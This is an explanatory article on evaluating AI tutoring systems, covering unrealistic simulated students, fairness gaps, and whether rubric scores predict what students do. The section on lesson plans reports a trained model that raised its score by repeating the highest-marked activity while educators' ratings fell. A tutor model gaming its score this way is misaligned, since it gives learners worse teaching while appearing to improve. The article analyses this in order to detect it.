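The models that had only instructions gave too many correct answers and asked for information too often. They rarely wandered off topic or just acknowledged what the tutor had said. They also wrote too much. Real students averaged about four words per message, while one version of GPT-4.1 averaged eleven. When a tutor asked if a student was happy to enter their answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a simulated one wrote, "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

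Training made the simulated students more realistic, though their messages became too short, averaging about two words. Some real students write a lot, some hardly write anything, and some sound helpless throughout, but with every model the simulated students all behaved in much the same way.

Matching the exact error is a very hard test, and Scarlatos and colleagues point out that nobody knows how high a perfect simulation could score, because real students are unpredictable. A simulated student could be useful without passing it. If 30% of real students add the bottom numbers of fractions, it would be enough for 30% of simulated students to do so, even if they don't correspond to the same individuals. But a simulation that gets too many answers right would fail this easier test as well.

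Simulated students that solve problems too easily can make a poor tutor look good. If the student solves the problem after any hint, a vague hint looks as effective as a precise one. The student also makes fewer mistakes, so there is less evidence about how the tutor handles them. *EduFair-Bench* tries to prevent this by telling its simulated student to struggle, but the resulting mistakes may not be the ones real students make.

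Simulated students may also be too polite. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, examined 9,490 chats from four tutoring benchmarks and five chatbots that real students had used. They measured how much the tutor scaffolded and how far the student went along with it. In the benchmarks, students usually answered the tutor's questions. Real students often ignored the chatbot's question and asked their own, which would be rude with a human tutor but has no social consequences with a machine.

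Some of this difference may have other causes. The benchmarks all covered school subjects, while most of the chatbots served university students, and people played the tutor in three of the four benchmarks. Still, a tutor that relies on the student answering every question will do better in a test than with a student at home late in the evening, who may not answer them all.

### How simulation can hide unfairness

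A test that uses the same simulated student for every group can show whether the tutor reacts to the group label, but not how students from different groups would respond to the teaching.

It can also miss a real gap. Suppose a tutor misunderstands half of the students who write very short messages, but only 10% of the rest. If 40% of one group and 10% of another write like this, the tutor will misunderstand

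0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

of the first group and

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%

of the other. If every simulated student writes in full sentences, the evaluator will find a rate of 10% for both groups and no gap at all.

An evaluator can simulate students from each group, but a language model told to play an English learner may produce a stereotype. The evaluator would then be measuring how the tutor treats the stereotype. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulations may be biased towards some groups and recommend checking them on each group before using them in education. Their own tests covered only maths and did not compare groups.

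### Do the scores predict what students do?

A score is more useful if it predicts something outside the test. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for a tutor's feedback with what students did next, using 10,235 student code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a program failed a check, an AI tutor based on GPT-4 commented on it, and the student could try again.

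The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. The newer tutor first picked likely misconceptions from a list written by instructors, then wrote feedback about them. An AI judge scored both tutors on MRBench's eight dimensions. It also compared each student's next attempt with the feedback to see which sentences the student had acted on, and whether they had done so correctly.

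Both tutors scored about 88% or more on every dimension, so the teaching scores hardly distinguished them. But depending on the assignment, students acted on 81% to 86% of the newer tutor's sentences, compared with 64% to 74% of the older tutor's. The two tutors taught different classes in different years, so some of this difference may be due to the students.

Feedback with better teaching scores was more likely to influence the student's next attempt. But it wasn't much more likely to lead to a correct change, and for one dimension the relationship was reversed:

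| Tutor | Advice applied correctly when the tutor withheld the answer | Advice applied correctly when the tutor revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 51% | 68% |
| Autumn 2025 | 53% | 79% |

Niousha and colleagues suggest that students were copying the answer. Scoring tutors by students' immediate success would therefore reward giving the answer away, while relying on the teaching score alone would reward withholding it, even if half the attempted changes went wrong. Neither score would show which students could write a similar program the following week, because the study didn't measure learning.

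Students could also rate the feedback, and did so for 38% of the submissions. Niousha and colleagues conclude that these ratings were more strongly associated with what students did with the feedback than with the teaching scores, but their figures give this little support. Their measure, pseudo R², is 0 when a model predicts no better than giving every piece of feedback the same chance of a good rating. It was only 0.0048 for the teaching scores and 0.0047 for students' behaviour. Using all the information together raised it only to 0.0064.

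The two measures of behaviour predicted ratings about as well as seven teaching dimensions did, and they are simpler to use. But neither approach predicted much about whether a student would find the feedback helpful.

### Why a higher score can mean worse teaching

A score that fails to predict good teaching does more damage when a developer trains a tutor to raise it. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained a model this way, and its lesson plans earned higher scores while educators' ratings of them fell.

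Before the training began, educators rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans 4.46 out of 5 on average and the eight highest-scoring plans 4.39. The score therefore gave no indication of which plans educators preferred. But 90% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so the educators had hardly distinguished between the plans.

A small example shows why averaging separate marks rewards repetition. Suppose a beginner's five-activity plan earns 0.8 for an activity with close guidance, 0.5 for one with light guidance and 0.1 for one with none. A plan that gradually withdraws its support might score

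(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.54

Five activities with close guidance score 0.8. However carefully experts set the marks, the highest-scoring plan under this method always repeats whichever activity earns the highest mark. The trained model produced such a plan for all 200 students it hadn't seen in training.

It also stopped adapting the kind of mental work it set to each student, and gave all 200 students repeated practice. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall average still rose because scores for the other choices improved.

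Repetition may not be the only reason educators' ratings dropped. The educators also read the trained model's descriptions of its activities, which used stock phrases that barely mentioned the student. But in their comments, many educators complained about monotony, and those who did gave lower ratings than the rest.

The researchers tried to fix the score by assuming the student made progress during the plan. This shrank the trained model's advantage from 0.37 to 0.07 but didn't clearly reverse it, so the score still didn't reflect what the educators had noticed.

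These were written plans rather than conversations, but many conversation scores have the same form. If a tutor earns a mark for every turn that contains a hint, the highest-scoring tutor gives a hint on every turn and never lets the student work alone. Before any training, a developer can check for this problem by working out what a perfect-scoring conversation would look like and asking a teacher whether they'd want it in their classroom.

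### What can logs from real use add?

Logs of conversations with real students avoid the problems of simulation. They can show how often students ignore a hint, when they give up, and whether they come back a week later with the same mistake. Students also bring up problems that no test designer thought of.

But someone reading a log can rarely tell why the student wrote something. A student who demands the answer may be avoiding the work, or may have finished it and want to check. Neagu and colleagues argue that skipping a tutor's questions isn't necessarily bad, since the tutor's plan may not suit what the student is trying to do. They criticise current scoring methods for using only what appears in the chat.

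Logs alone can't establish the tutor's effect. Students choose when to use it and what to ask, so a group that gets more full solutions may simply have asked for more. To measure that effect, the company would have to randomly assign students to different versions of the tutor, then connect the logs to results on a later test taken without it.

If a log doesn't record students' groups, an evaluator who wants to check fairness might guess them from names or writing. Suppose the guess is wrong for 20% of students in each of two groups, and the errors are unrelated to how the tutor taught. If the groups are the same size, a real gap of 10 points will look like 6. Guessing hides more of the gap when one group is small. If one group makes up only a tenth of the students, more than two thirds of those guessed to be in it will actually belong to the other group, and the gap will look like about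 3 points.

Asking students is more accurate, but some will refuse, and the answers are sensitive. Conversations can still identify students after names are removed, because students may mention their school, their teacher or a diagnosis. An evaluator who deletes those passages may also delete the reason the tutor changed its approach.

A company could reduce the risk by storing students' group information separately, scoring the conversations without it, and publishing averages only for large groups. But the published results would then leave out students with a rare disability or an uncommon first language, and a tutor could teach them badly without anyone outside the company finding out.
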